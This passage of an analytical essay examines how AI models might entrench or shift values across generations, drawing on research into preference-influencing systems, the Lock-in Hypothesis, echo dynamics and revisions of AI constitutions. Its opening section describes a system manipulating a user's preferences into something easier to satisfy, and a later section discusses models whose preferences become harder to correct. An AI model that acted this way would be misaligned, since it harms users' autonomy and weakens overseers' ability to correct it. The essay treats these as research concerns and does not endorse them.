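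Keeping the system aligned to Bob's original preferences avoids this outcome only if those preferences were good. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, even if he later begins to doubt. Retraining the system regularly may not help, because Bob, once influenced, will ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. Five have rough counterparts when a whole society's values change:

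| Preferences the system maximises | Counterpart for a society | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user's initial ones | The public when the model is released | Entrenches old views |
| Those the user has at each moment | The public as it changes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The user's final ones | A later public, looking back | Ignores how people came to approve |
| Those the user would have had without the system | The public as it would be without AI | Rules out improving on that path |
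| One privileged set | What people would want on reflection | Somebody has to choose the set |

Bob lives to judge what the system did to him, but many of the people who objected to a change in their society's values will be dead by the time it is complete. Later approval is therefore even weaker evidence in a society's case than in Bob's.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule: a system may act only if every version of the user would find the result at least as good as having no system at all. In the example of Bob, this means the system may not intervene. Applied to generations, the rule would allow much ordinary help, since people of all ages want working software and clear explanations of their medicines, but it would rule out most advice on questions that divide the generations.

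### A cohort that never leaves

Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lived forever. A model with fixed values would have a similar effect if people kept using it and learning from it. Human cohorts lose their influence as they die, but each new cohort could get advice from the same fixed model.

Suppose that 25-year-olds in the invented society form their views partly by asking a model, whose answer gets a quarter of the weight. Without the model, they would score 74 in 2040 and 86 in 2060. A model fixed at 54 would lower those scores to 69 and 78, so its pull would grow from 5 points to 8. A model that developers kept matched to the public's average, which would be 66 in 2040 and 78 in 2060, would lower the young people's scores by only 2 points each time. (The true effect of the updated model would be slightly larger, since its influence on the young would also lower the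 average it had to match.)

Companies replace their models often, so a single model is unlikely to advise people for 40 years. But its influence can last longer, because text it generated can enter the training data of later models, and it can be used to score their answers.

Updating has a different risk. If people learn from a model that learns from people, they may mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this feedback could cause "lock-in", a state in which a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade away.

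#### The mathematics of an echo

In the mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user regularly makes a new measurement with some random error. The users tell the AI system what they believe, the system combines their beliefs, and each user combines the result with their own evidence. Users mistakenly treat the system's answer as independent, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become overconfident, and report their overconfident beliefs to the system.

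The outcome depends on

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the system's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the system. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it by a factor of ten. The product shows how much an echo grows or shrinks each time it travels from the users to the system and back. If it is 1 or less, everyone's beliefs eventually converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of something false.

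With 100 users, the product passes 1 when both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the system averages its users, so that its trust in each of 100 users is 0.01, the product equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the system more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows.

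Two features of the model limit what it can show about generations. First, the model covers only questions with a true answer, and many moral questions may not have one. For those, the comparable danger is that opinions that spread early by chance become permanent. Second, its users never die, and no new ones arrive. In a real society, new cohorts would bring what Mannheim called fresh contact, which could weaken an echo unless they learned their first opinions from the same system.

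#### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next used copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. They gave these simulated people starting opinions on one of four subjects from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. On every subject, their opinions ended up close together near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, opinions began in two opposing camps, averaging near the middle, and finished around 0.9.

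These simulations show that the feedback can produce extreme agreement even though the authority starts with no opinions. But the researchers told the simulated people to trust the authority, and everyone involved was a copy of the same model. Real people vary more and have other sources of information.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between people and OpenAI's models over one year. They picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. To measure the diversity of these value-laden concepts, they arranged all concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and calculated how far apart the value-laden ones tended to be. Over the year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

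The researchers also checked whether diversity began to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A change in the trend at that point is better evidence of the model's effect than a steady decline, because most other causes would not shift on the same day. On their main measure, diversity began to fall faster at all three switches, though some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for one switch. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

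Qiu and colleagues call this evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops happened. The measure also reflects what people wrote about, not what they believed. If more users asked about abortion and fewer about taxes, diversity could fall without anyone changing their opinion on either. An experiment that randomly gave people different versions of a chatbot and surveyed their values before and after would be much more informative. The researchers suggest that outsiders could run similar experiments with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies.

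The results are a reason to watch for lock-in, but they don't establish that it is happening. Personalised models might not prevent it. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A chatbot that adapted to each user's age could make each generation more certain of its own views without narrowing the gap between generations.

### Revising published principles

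Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that people who proposed moral principles for AI never included an escape clause in case the principles were wrong. Developers can now rewrite the principles they publish, which is a simple escape clause. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, several times since publishing it in May 2024.

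A revision to a company's written principles works much like a period effect, because it can change the answers of all the company's new models at once, regardless of who wrote their training text. Revising the principles is therefore a quick way to correct a skew, but it also gives the few people who write them a great deal of influence over users of every generation. If the company published who proposed each change and why, older and younger readers could see whether a revision followed a new argument, a shift in public opinion or a change of staff.

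Rewriting a document may also become easier than changing a model. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that as models become more competent, their own preferences will become harder to change, and that beyond some point, reversing one will increasingly damage other abilities. Researchers would test this by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse a model's refusal to do something, and how much the model's score on an unrelated test falls. If the prediction is correct, a company that waits for moral debates to settle before correcting its models may find that the correction takes more fine-tuning and does more damage to their other abilities.

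The example of Bob suggests another problem with revision. If a company asks the public whether its principles need changing after people have spent years talking to models trained on those principles, they might approve because the principles are good or because the models have persuaded them. Surveys from before chatbots became common, such as the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, are free of that influence, but they are getting older. A company that used them to check its principles in 2040 would have to separate the influence of chatbots from about two decades of ordinary change in values.
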